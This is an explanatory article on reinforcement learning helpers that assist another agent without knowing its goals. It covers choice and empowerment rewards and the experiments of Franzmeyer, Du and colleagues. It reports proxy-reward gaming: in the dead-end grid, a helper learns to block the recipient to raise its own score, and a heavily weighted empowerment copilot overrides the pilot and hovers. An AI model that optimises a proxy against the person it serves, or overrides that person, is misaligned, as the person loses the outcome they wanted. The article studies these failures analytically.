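# How AI agents can help each other without knowing each other's goals

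## Helping an agent whose reward function is hidden

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward function is the rule that sets how much reward it gets for each outcome. Many agents work alongside others whose reward functions they cannot read. For example, a warehouse robot may work beside machines from another maker, and a coding assistant may work for a programmer who has not said what the program is for. Research on assistance studies how to build an agent, the helper, that leaves another agent, the recipient, better off without access to the recipient's reward function. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) gives the usual reason the reward function is hidden. People find it hard to express their goals in full, and the goals may be ambiguous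 or even contradictory. Papers on the subject call the recipient the leader, the user or the human, although in most experiments it is a program.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small test in which two agents move on a grid with a door between them. An apple on the helper's side is worth one point to the recipient and nothing to the helper. Only the helper can open the door, by standing on a switch, and the door closes as soon as the helper steps off. The helper observes where both agents are, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there. It can't tell from this that the recipient wants the apple. As far as the helper can tell, the recipient might want to reach an empty corner beyond the door, or might already have all it needs where it is.

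### The setting as a Markov game

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. Any other agent in such a model is part of the environment and never adapts. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed a wider model for learners that share an environment. A Markov game has

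- a set of states (in the door example, the positions of the two agents, the door and the apple);
- a set of actions for each agent (step in one of four directions, or stay still);
- transition probabilities, which depend on the current state and on the actions of all the agents together;
- a separate reward function for each agent.

Whether the recipient's step to the right succeeds depends on where the helper stands, because the transitions depend on every agent's actions. The agents also have separate rewards, so the apple can matter to one and not to the other.

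A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to pick its action in each state. Each agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward it receives k steps from now. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an apple six steps away is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53 points, now; with γ = 0.1, it is worth a millionth of a point. Littman also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

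Experiments on helping often simplify the game by fixing one agent's policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the recipient while the helper moved at random, then froze the recipient's policy and trained the helper. A frozen recipient is part of the helper's environment, so the helper faces an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the designer has to choose the helper's reward. On the grid, the results were the same when both agents learned together from scratch.

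### A recipient that usually picks the better action

The helper's designer also needs some assumption about how the recipient behaves, since an open door does no good to a recipient that never goes through it. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and then carries on with its policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks a with probability

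π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every available action a′. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent favours better actions, from random choice at zero to optimal choice as β goes to infinity. Suppose the recipient stands at the open door, and going through is worth 0.8, waiting 0.7 and turning back 0.6. At β = 0 it does each a third of the time. At β = 10 it goes through 67 per cent of the time, waits 24 per cent and turns back 9 per cent. At β = 100 it almost always goes through.

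The formula follows from Luce's choice axiom, a principle from mathematical psychology under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. The axiom works poorly when options are nearly identical, which *LESS is More* (2020) describes as the duplicates problem. If the recipient at the door gains a second, equivalent way of waiting, its chance of going through at β = 10 drops from 67 to 53 per cent, although nothing of substance has changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to know the value of every action exactly, a demanding assumption for an agent that is supposed to choose imperfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the model is useful but argues that inferring human preferences accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality.

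These defects matter most to a helper that infers goals from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recounts two theoretical results. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not, in general, determine both an agent's reward function and how the agent acts on it. Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong assumption about how the agent acts on its reward function almost always leads to inferring a wrong reward function. A helper that only gives the recipient more options needs a much weaker assumption, that the recipient tends to use an option when it is worth using.

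### Shared rewards and opposed rewards

Knowing a team's goal does not by itself make an agent help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested language models in about the easiest version of a team with a shared, known reward. Ten copies of one model play for twenty rounds, all instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Each has tasks that need information held by the others, and messages are free. Perfect play completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, managed 17 per cent of that. When software sent all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the figure was 15 per cent; when software answered and o3 only had to ask and submit, it was 95 per cent. The model could do the tasks but mostly failed to pass on what others needed. Small payments for truthful sharing improved results in models with this weakness, so the helper's own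 incentives need attention too.

Agents with opposed interests pose a different problem. Littman's experiments used a zero-sum game, in which one agent tries to raise a reward and the other tries to lower it. Each agent sensibly aims to do as well as possible against the worst opponent, and its best policy may need to be random, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a predictable player loses. An opponent gains by hiding its plans, but the recipient behind the door has no such motive, and its goal is hidden only because the helper cannot read it.

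In some work on assistance, agents share a reward function that one of them doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs, set by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) likewise studies a learner that has no access to the joint reward and whose partner may act suboptimally. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead give the helper a substitute reward that can be computed without the recipient's reward.

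### Three routes to helping

A helper that doesn't know another agent's goal can take actions that would be useful for almost any goal, infer the goal from the agent's behavior, or ask the agent what its goal is.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that operates four doors to show how helping without knowing the goal differs from inferring it. A person is heading for door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal mistakenly settles on B. A robot that works without the goal opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person would not fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes another method that doesn't need the goal, which rewards the helper according to how much the recipient's actions influence what happens later. A helper can also combine inference with asking. In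 one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot learning to make coffee watches its owner and also asks what a button is for. But Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that questions interrupt the user and can make the exchange a burden.

### What the helper can observe

Every method needs some view of the state of the environment, and the further requirements differ.

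| Method | What it needs besides the state |
|---|---|
| Raising the variety of states the recipient can reach, its choice (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | A record of transitions between states; in large environments, an estimate of the recipient's policy |
| Raising the influence its actions could have, its empowerment (Du and colleagues) | The moves open to the recipient and a way to simulate their results |
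| Raising the influence of the actions it actually takes (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*) | The recipient's actions |
| Inferring the reward function (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The recipient's actions and a prior, meaning initial probabilities, over possible reward functions |
| Asking | A channel for messages |
| Supervised baseline, the usual standard of comparison | The recipient's reward |

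In practice, an agent may be able to see the recipient's state but not their actions. A camera can record that a person is still standing at the door without recording whether they pushed it. For this reason, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists the need for access to the recipient's actions among its main limitations.

Some experiments also gave the helper more information than the method is meant to require. On the door grid, Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper estimated the recipient's choice from transitions it had watched. In their two larger tests, a foraging game and a game of tag, they computed the helper's reward directly from the recipient's policy so that errors in estimating the policy would not affect the results. Those tests therefore show how well the reward works when the estimate is perfect, but not how well a helper would do from observation alone. Du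 and colleagues tested a helper that steered a simulated lunar lander jointly with a pilot. The helper could not observe the landing site, but its training reward depended partly on landing there, so some of its skill may have come from that reward.

### Whose reward counts

The recipient's reward is the measure of whether a helper is helping. A helper trained on a substitute for that reward will usually become good at raising the substitute, so a rise in the helper's own reward shows only that training worked.

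Franzmeyer and colleagues show how far the helper's reward and the recipient's success can diverge. In a variant of the grid, the door is always open and the apple sits at the end of a narrow dead end, so the recipient can fetch it without help. The helper is rewarded for how much choice the recipient has, which is low inside the dead end. With a short look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper learned to stand permanently in the entrance. This kept the recipient's choice high, so the helper scored well while the recipient got nothing. An experimenter who checked only the helper's reward would have missed the problem. A longer look-ahead combined with a high discount factor fixed it.

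To score a helper by the recipient's reward, the experimenter must know that reward, even though the helper does not. This is easy when the recipient is a program, as most are. The "human" in Du and colleagues' grid experiment is a simple routine that moves greedily towards its goal. In the cooking game of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, it is a policy trained by imitation, and the paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates both the user and a bystander with fixed policies, so neither adapts to repeated interference from the helper.

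A few studies included people. Du and colleagues had 20 participants fly the lander and counted successful landings. Ellis and colleagues ran a study with 18 programmers, as well as tests in which a language model played the programmer. In the human study, they recorded which assistant each programmer preferred and how much suggested code each accepted and later deleted. Nobody can directly observe a person's reward function, so such studies rely on task success and stated preference. The rest of the evidence comes from artificial agents helping other artificial agents.

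### Entropy and mutual information

The substitutes that stand in for the recipient's reward mostly come from information theory, and two quantities are enough to follow them.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. A fair coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair four-sided die has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

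Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of Y minus the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Suppose someone rolls a fair four-sided die and lays a coin heads up if the number is even and tails up if it is odd. The coin's entropy is 1 bit for an observer who has not seen the die and 0 for one who has, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The calculation gives the same answer in the other direction, because seeing the coin cuts the possible numbers from four to two, which lowers the die's entropy from 2 bits to 1. If the person lays the coin the wrong way up one time in ten, seeing the die leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If they toss the coin and ignore the die, the mutual information is zero.

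Now suppose the recipient rolls the die to choose among four directions, and let Y be its position one step later. On open floor, each number leads to a different cell, so the position has 2 bits of entropy and the roll gives 2 bits of information about it. If the recipient is in a corridor with a shut door in front of it, one roll in four moves it back and the other three leave it where it is, which gives 0.81 bits. If the door is open, one roll in four moves it back, one moves it forward and two leave it where it is, which gives 1.5 bits. A helper could calculate that opening the door adds 0.69 bits without knowing about the apple.

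So far, the entropy of the recipient's position has equalled the mutual information between its roll and its position, because the roll fully determines where it ends up. Now suppose the floor throws the recipient into a random neighbouring cell whatever it rolls. Its position still has 2 bits of entropy, but the mutual information is zero because the roll no longer affects the position. A helper rewarded for entropy would rate this floor as highly as open ground, while one rewarded for mutual information would rate it as low as a locked box.

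## Rewarding the helper for the recipient's choices

A helper that doesn't know what the recipient wants can still work out where the recipient could go. Franzmeyer and colleagues (ICLR 2022) therefore reward the helper at each step with a number called the recipient's choice, which is higher when the recipient could soon be in more different states. The helper learns to keep that number high over time.

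Suppose the recipient behind the closed door could be in any of 4 cells a few steps from now, or any of 9 if the door were open. The helper gets more reward with the door open. The method rests on the hypothesis that a recipient that can reach more states will usually be better placed for whatever task it has.

### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues define choice in three ways. Each definition starts from the states the recipient could be in n steps from now if it keeps following its policy. The number n is the horizon. The notation P(s′ | s) means the probability that the recipient will be in state s′ in n steps if it is in state s now.

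Discrete choice is the number of states with a probability above zero:

DCₙ(s) = |{s′ : P(s′ | s) > 0}|

The recipient can reach 4 states with the door shut and 9 with it open. This count is easy to interpret, but a state that the recipient enters once in a million attempts adds as much to it as one entered every time. Counting also becomes impractical in large environments, and it fails where positions are continuous because the slightest shift produces a new state.

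Entropic choice is the entropy of the same distribution:

ECₙ(s) = −Σ P(s′ | s) log₂ P(s′ | s)

If the cells are equally likely, the recipient has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of entropic choice with the door closed and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with it open, so the helper gains 1.17 bits for every step it keeps the door open. Entropic choice never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice, and is lower when the recipient favours some states over others. If the door is open but the recipient ends up where it started 60 per cent of the time, and in each of the other eight cells equally often, discrete choice is still 9, while entropic choice is only 2.17 bits, slightly more than the 2 bits with the door closed. The helper can estimate entropy by sampling possible futures, which makes this measure more practical in large environments.

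Immediate choice is a simplification of entropic choice. It sets the horizon to one step and assumes that every action leads to a different state. The probability of each next state is then the probability of the action that leads there, so the measure reduces to the entropy of the recipient's policy π:

IC(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

This measure takes much less computation because it doesn't require predicting future states. It assumes that different actions lead to different places, which is mostly true for an agent moving over open ground but not for one facing a wall, where several actions may leave it in the same place. The table compares the measures one step ahead for a recipient that can move in four directions. In the first three rows, the recipient chooses each direction with equal probability.

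| Situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 states | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Corridor, door shut | 2 states | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Corridor, door open | 3 states | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Open floor, recipient picks one direction 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent | 4 states | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits |

In the corridor, immediate choice is 2 bits whether the door is open or shut, because a recipient that acts at random tries to walk through the door equally often in both cases. Immediate choice can reward a helper for opening the door only if the recipient then acts differently. A trained recipient often will, so the measure depends on how much the recipient has already learned about its surroundings.

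### A better option can lower the helper's reward

A more serious problem is that a helper can lose reward for making one of the recipient's options much better. In the last row of the table, the recipient has the same four directions as in the first row, but one is now clearly the best, and immediate choice drops from 2 bits to 0.24.

The Boltzmann-rational recipient at the open door has β = 10 and values of 0.8 for going through, 0.7 for waiting and 0.6 for turning back, so its immediate choice is 1.20 bits. If the helper clears a path to the apple, the value of going through rises to 1.2. The recipient then goes through 99 per cent of the time, and its immediate choice falls to 0.08 bits. If the helper instead spoils the apple, so that all three options are worth the same, immediate choice rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The helper therefore earns least when it clears the path, even though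 that leaves the recipient best off.

Entropic choice has the same weakness because it also depends on the recipient's policy. A recipient that reliably walks straight to an apple ends up in a predictable place, so its entropic choice is low at any horizon. Discrete choice largely avoids the problem, because a Boltzmann-rational recipient gives every action some probability and discrete choice counts every reachable state equally, however unlikely. The drawback is that it gives an open route no more weight than one the recipient has almost no chance of taking.

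None of the measures depends on whether the recipient has any use for the states it can reach. An empty storeroom adds as much to discrete choice as a room of the same size full of apples. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* addresses this with a reward meant to help the recipient reach the states it wants, rather than all states.

### Leaving out the helper's own movements

In a Markov game, the state includes both agents' positions, so a helper could raise the state's entropy just by moving unpredictably. Suppose the recipient is shut in with 4 equally likely cells while the helper wanders at random among 8 cells of its own. There are 32 equally likely arrangements, so the entropy is 5 bits. If the helper instead opens the door by going to the switch and staying there, the recipient can be in any of 9 cells and the helper in only one, so the entropy is 3.17 bits. A helper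 rewarded for the raw entropy of the state would therefore get a higher reward by wandering than by opening the door.

Franzmeyer and colleagues solve this by conditioning the estimate on the helper's own actions over the same n steps. Write Sₙ for the state after n steps and A for the sequence of actions the helper takes on the way. Entropic choice becomes

ECₙ(s) = H(Sₙ | A, s) = H(Sₙ, A | s) − H(A | s).

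The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty about the final state and the helper's actions, minus the uncertainty about the helper's actions alone. Anyone who knows every move the helper made also knows where it ended up, so its wandering no longer adds to the reward. In the example, the helper now earns 2 bits if it wanders and 3.17 bits if it stands on the switch. Immediate choice doesn't need this correction because it involves only the recipient's actions.

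Taken literally, the formula penalises a helper for following the recipient closely, which is often part of good help. Suppose the recipient tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right, and the helper then follows. The helper's actions reveal which way the recipient went, so the conditional entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, even though the recipient can still go either way. Fixing the helper's actions in advance when computing choice avoids this problem, but the estimate then leaves out anything the helper might do in response to the recipient.

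### Learning what the recipient can reach

To compute discrete or entropic choice, the helper needs the probabilities P(s′ | s). On the grids, it estimated them by recording the recipient's moves from state to state, without needing to know which actions the recipient took. For each pair of states, it divided the number of moves from state i to state j by the number of times the recipient was in state i. These estimates form a transition matrix, T, with one row for each starting state. The nth power of T gives the probabilities n steps ahead.

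A corridor of three cells shows how this works. The recipient steps left or right with equal probability and stays where it is if something blocks its way. There is a door between the middle cell and the right-hand one. If the door is open, watching for long enough gives a matrix close to this:

| From | To left cell | To middle cell | To right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
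| Middle cell | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right cell | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the recipient starts in the left cell. Squaring the matrix shows that, with the door open, it will be in the left cell two steps later with probability 0.5 and in each of the others with probability 0.25, an entropy of 1.5 bits. With the door shut, it will be in the left or middle cell with equal probability, an entropy of 1 bit. Opening the door therefore adds half a bit at a horizon of two steps. It adds nothing at a horizon of one step, because the recipient cannot get through the door that soon.

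The helper needs separate estimates for the open and the closed door, and it can collect data on the open door only by standing on the switch. If it has never stood there while the recipient was in the middle cell, it has no record of the recipient going through the door. It has to see this happen by chance while exploring before it can learn from the reward to open the door on purpose.

Small samples also make the recipient appear to have less choice than it does. Suppose the recipient moves to one of four cells with equal probability, so its true entropy is 2 bits. After one observation, the helper estimates an entropy of zero. After two, it estimates 1 bit if the outcomes differ and zero if they match, which averages 0.75 bits. Without correction, a helper tends to underrate situations it has rarely seen, including those it could create for the recipient but has hardly tried.

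### The training loop

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the helper on the grids with Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which an agent keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of each action in each state. When the recipient's policy no longer changes, each training step goes as follows.

1. The helper observes the state s and picks an action a, usually the one with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one.
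2. The recipient acts according to its policy, and the environment moves to a new state s′.
3. The helper adds the recipient's move to its record and updates its estimate of T.
4. The helper computes the recipient's choice in the new state, C(s′), and takes it as its reward.
5. The helper updates the value of the action it took: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [C(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]. The maximum runs over the helper's possible next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

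The loop never uses the recipient's reward. Over many repetitions, the helper learns to maximise the discounted sum of the recipient's choice, C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …, where Cₖ is the recipient's choice k steps from now.

The horizon n sets how far ahead the helper looks when it measures the recipient's choice in a given state. The discount factor γ sets how much the helper values the recipient's choice in later states. Suppose the switch is three steps away and the open door adds 1.17 bits per step from then on. With γ = 0.7, that gain is worth 0.7³ × 1.17 / (1 − 0.7), or about 1.3 bits, at the start. With γ = 0.1, it is worth about 0.001 bits, which small errors in the helper's estimates could easily hide.

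### Opening the door and standing clear

Franzmeyer and colleagues first checked the three measures of choice without a helper. They let a recipient move at random on a grid and computed each measure in every cell. All three were higher in open areas than near walls, and lowest in the dead end.

They then trained helpers on the two grids, using horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, and checked whether the recipient got the apple in each case. On the door grid, where the recipient needs help, a helper with a long horizon and a high discount factor learned to walk to the switch and stay there, and the recipient got the apple. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, the helper learned nothing useful and the recipient failed.

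On the dead-end grid, a helper with a high discount factor blocked the entrance when its horizon was short, but moved to a cell well away from the recipient's path when its horizon was long.

A simplified version of the dead end shows why the horizon matters. A room of three by three cells has a dead end three cells long leading off the middle of one side. The recipient can step to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. At the far end of the dead end, it can only stay or step back, so it has two possible states one step later. If the helper blocks the entrance while the recipient is next to it in the room, the recipient has four. A helper with a one-step horizon therefore counts the recipient as having more choice when it is shut out of the dead end, and a high discount factor makes it worthwhile for the helper to walk over and stay in the entrance.

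With a horizon of 12 steps, blocking the entrance to the dead end no longer appears to help the recipient and instead reduces its choices. The recipient has time to walk out of the dead end and reach any cell in the room, so being inside barely limits it. It can reach 11 of the 12 cells from wherever it is if the helper stands in a corner of the room, but only the 9 cells of the room if the helper blocks the entrance.

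A long horizon combined with a high discount factor worked on both grids, so Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend it. But they could see which settings worked because they knew where the apple was and whether the recipient got it. Someone deploying a helper for a recipient with unknown goals would have to choose a horizon without that information. The horizon needed also depends on the layout. If the recipient were inside a dead end 30 cells long and could not get out within 12 steps, a 12-step horizon would give a poor estimate of its choice.

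### AvE on the same grids

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested AvE, Du and colleagues' method, which rewards a helper for the variety of states that the recipient could reach by acting at random. On the door grid, the AvE helper opened the door with horizons of 2 to 5 steps and failed with others. On the dead-end grid, it stayed out of the recipient's way with horizons of 1 and 2 steps but blocked the recipient with longer ones, so only a horizon of 2 steps worked on both grids.

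A designer could therefore have solved both grids with either method, but would have had to choose AvE's horizon more carefully. Lengthening the horizon stopped the blocking under the choice reward but caused it under AvE. These are only two small grids, and the comparison comes from the researchers who proposed the choice reward. In Du and colleagues' grid experiments, a helper using AvE had to free a simulated human trapped by blocks, and the human reached its goal in 99 to 100 per cent of trials.

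*Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), an anonymous report, tested the choice reward on a grid with two doors. The helper learned almost nothing in a million steps, though the authors suspected a fault in their own implementation.

### Foraging for apples

The next experiment used level-based foraging, a game in which two agents move around a grid collecting apples. To collect one, both agents must stand next to it at the same time, on different sides, so an agent with an unhelpful partner gets nothing. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained two agents together with a shared reward for each apple. They then stopped training one of them, made it the recipient, and paired it with an untrained helper.

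Predicting many steps ahead would have taken too much computation here, so the researchers used immediate choice. Before training the helper, they checked whether the recipient has more immediate choice when it is more successful. On the paper's percentage scale, the recipient's immediate choice averaged 19.1 per cent with a partner that moved at random and 55.3 per cent with a cooperative one. The recipient also collected more apples with the cooperative partner, so choice and success rose together, as the hypothesis predicts.

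This comparison covers only two kinds of partner, and they differ in more than how much they help. The recipient had trained with a cooperative partner, so a random one puts it in situations it seldom met in training, and this alone could change how evenly it spreads its actions. The rules of this particular game could also explain why immediate choice rises with success. A recipient standing beside an apple with nobody on the other side may have only one sensible option, which is to wait. Once a partner arrives and they collect the apple, the recipient can go after any of the other apples.

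The training results are stronger evidence, because the helper was trying to raise the measure and could have found a way to raise it without helping. It learned to join the recipient at the apples. By the end of training, the recipient collected about as much reward as it did with a supervised helper, which received the recipient's reward directly, and far more than it did with a random partner.

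Here and in the game of tag, the helper's reward was computed from the recipient's actual policy. This spared the helper from estimation errors, but the policy also contains information about what the recipient values, because the recipient learned it from its own reward. When one apple is much more attractive than another, the recipient's action probabilities reflect that, and their entropy changes accordingly. The helper received only that entropy, a single number per step, and never the reward itself, but its training signal still depended on a policy that an outside observer could not normally read.

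Learning the same thing by observation would take a lot of data. On an eight-by-eight board, two agents can be arranged in 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways. With four apples, each either present or collected, a single layout of apples has about 64,500 states, and the helper would need to observe the recipient several times in each. A neural network could generalise from similar states and need far fewer observations, but its errors would affect the helper's reward.

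### Protecting the recipient in a game of tag

In the third experiment, the agents moved continuously around an arena rather than from cell to cell. A group of pursuers received a reward each time they caught the recipient, while the recipient lost reward for being caught or for leaving the arena. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the pursuers and the recipient without helpers, then stopped their training and added three helpers. Each helper received the recipient's immediate choice as its reward, with a small penalty for leaving the arena.

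The helpers learned to protect the recipient by getting between it and the pursuers, although their reward included no term for pursuers or being caught. When a pursuer is close behind, the recipient has one clearly best direction to run in, so the entropy of its policy is low. If something holds the pursuers back, the recipient can reasonably go in several directions, and the entropy rises. Immediate choice was misleading in the apple example because it is low whenever one action is clearly best, but this property is useful here because the recipient in this game has one clearly best action mainly when it is in danger.

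The pursuers caught the recipient least often when it had helpers trained on immediate choice, and second least often when it had supervised helpers. They caught it more often when its helpers moved at random or were trained only to stay inside the arena, and when it had no helpers.

Helpers rewarded for the recipient's immediate choice could outperform supervised helpers, even though the supervised helpers were trained on the outcome the experimenters measured. The supervised helpers must therefore have fallen short of the best possible policy for their reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this reward was too sparse. A supervised helper received a signal only when a pursuer caught the recipient. If that happens twice in 100 steps, the other 98 give no direct feedback, and the helper has to work out which of its earlier movements led to the catches. Immediate choice changes from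 step to step, so a helper that moves into a pursuer's path can earn more reward straight away.

On this explanation, the result shows that immediate choice was easier to learn from than the recipient's true reward, not that choice is a better aim. Researchers could test this by also giving the supervised helpers more frequent feedback, such as a reward for the distance between the recipient and the nearest pursuer. If the explanation is right, their disadvantage should shrink or disappear.

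The set-up also made protection easier. The pursuers had learned to chase in an arena without helpers, and Franzmeyer and colleagues did not let them see the helpers or adapt to them. Pursuers that kept learning might find a way around the helpers, which would then have to adapt to the pursuers' changing tactics. But the recipient could not see the helpers either, so it could not deliberately shelter behind them, which probably made the helpers' job harder.

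### Sharing resources

The fourth experiment, reported in an appendix, tested the method on a resource-sharing task and measured how often it ended in failure.

| Helper | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.336 |
| Supervised | 0.081 |
| Trained on choice | 0.071 to 0.082 |

Helpers trained on choice cut the failure rate by more than three quarters compared with a random helper. Their failure rates ranged from slightly below the supervised result to slightly above it, but results varied too much between runs to say which method did better. A designer who knew the recipient's reward would have gained no clear advantage from using it on this task.

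## Measuring how much the recipient's actions matter

Choice measures depend on where the recipient may end up, whether or not its own actions take it there. Empowerment measures only the variety of outcomes that comes from the recipient's actions.

### The most an agent could influence

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure as a goal any agent could use, whatever its task. One of their examples is the board game Othello, in which a player with more available moves is better off on average.

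They treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a message into the world by choosing a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and reads what arrives in its sensors n steps later, Sₙ. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which means the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve:

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s), where the maximum runs over all probability distributions for Aⁿ.

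Empowerment is measured in bits and is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. Work on assistance usually replaces the agent's sensor reading with the state of the environment, and the helper tries to raise the recipient's empowerment instead of its own.

If each action always has the same result, the best distribution over actions makes all the distinguishable outcomes equally likely, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A recipient in a corridor with a shut door ahead can step back or stay put, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. Opening the door adds a third outcome and raises empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A recipient that picked its direction with a four-sided die had only 0.81 bits with the door shut and 1.5 bits with it open, because staying put was the most likely outcome.

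Randomness does not increase empowerment. On the floor that moves the recipient to a random neighbouring cell, entropic choice is 2 bits but empowerment is 0. A helper can therefore raise empowerment by 2 bits by making the recipient's actions determine which cell it moves to.

### The influence an agent actually has

Empowerment measures what the recipient could do under the best possible policy for sending information, which may be very different from the policy it follows. Suppose it stands before two doors that lead to different rooms. Its empowerment is 1 bit, but if it takes the left door 90 per cent of the time, its actions carry only 0.47 bits of information about where it ends up. This is its effective empowerment, the mutual information under its actual policy. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the original measure potential empowerment because it is the maximum effective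 empowerment possible from a given state.

| Situation | Entropic choice | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, recipient uses four directions equally | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Floor throws recipient into one of four cells at random | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Two doors, recipient takes one 90 per cent of the time | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| The same, but each door leads to the wrong room one time in ten | 0.68 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |

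In the last row, the faulty doors raise the recipient's entropic choice by making its position harder to predict, but its influence falls by more than half.

Definitions of effective empowerment cover different stretches of time. Yang and colleagues measure how much information a sequence of actions carries about the state it ends in. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures how much information a single action carries about a state a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely to be sampled. When the discount factor γ is 0.9, the sampled state is about ten steps ahead on average.

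The effective empowerment of a single action never exceeds the recipient's immediate choice (the entropy of its policy), because an action cannot carry more information than that entropy. Effective empowerment therefore has the same weakness as immediate choice and can fall when a helper makes one option much better.

How much this matters depends on how varied the recipient's goals are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that if a recipient pursues each goal without any randomness, all the information its actions carry comes from differences between its goals. If such a recipient always wants the same apple and walks straight to it, its effective empowerment is zero. If it is equally likely to want an apple to the north, south, east or west, and nothing blocks its way, its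 effective empowerment is 2 bits. The measure therefore suits cases where the recipient's goal changes from one occasion to the next and the helper cannot tell which goal currently applies.

### Estimating empowerment by simulation

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the maximum in the definition of empowerment by repeatedly adjusting the action probabilities. It requires a table of every action sequence and its results, so it works only in small environments. Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), the method of Du and colleagues, uses simulation instead. On a grid, the helper simulates 1,000 sequences of moves from the current state, assuming only that the recipient can step into any free neighbouring cell. It then takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. Where positions are continuous, the helper uses the variance of the final positions. It multiplies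 the result by a weight and adds it to any reward it already has, such as a penalty for collisions.

Du and colleagues compared AvE with goal inference on a grid where four heavy blocks hemmed in the recipient and only the helper could move them.

| Helper | Recipient reached its goal | Average steps when it did |
|---|---|---|
| AvE | 100% | 4.8 |
| AvE with variance instead of counting | 100% | 6.71 |
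| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The failures happened when a helper that was mistaken or unsure about the goal pushed a block on top of it. The recipient then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and both stayed there until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. AvE avoided these failures, but the recipients it helped took almost twice as long as those whose helper had a short, correct list of goals.

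Each participant in the lunar lander study flew with an ordinary copilot and with one whose training also rewarded the variance of the lander's possible final positions. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the first and 33 per cent with the second. The second copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which gave the pilot more time to steer. The weight on the bonus had to be small, because with a large weight the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A landed craft has few places left to go, so training that mainly rewards a helper for keeping many futures possible also rewards it for preventing the landing.

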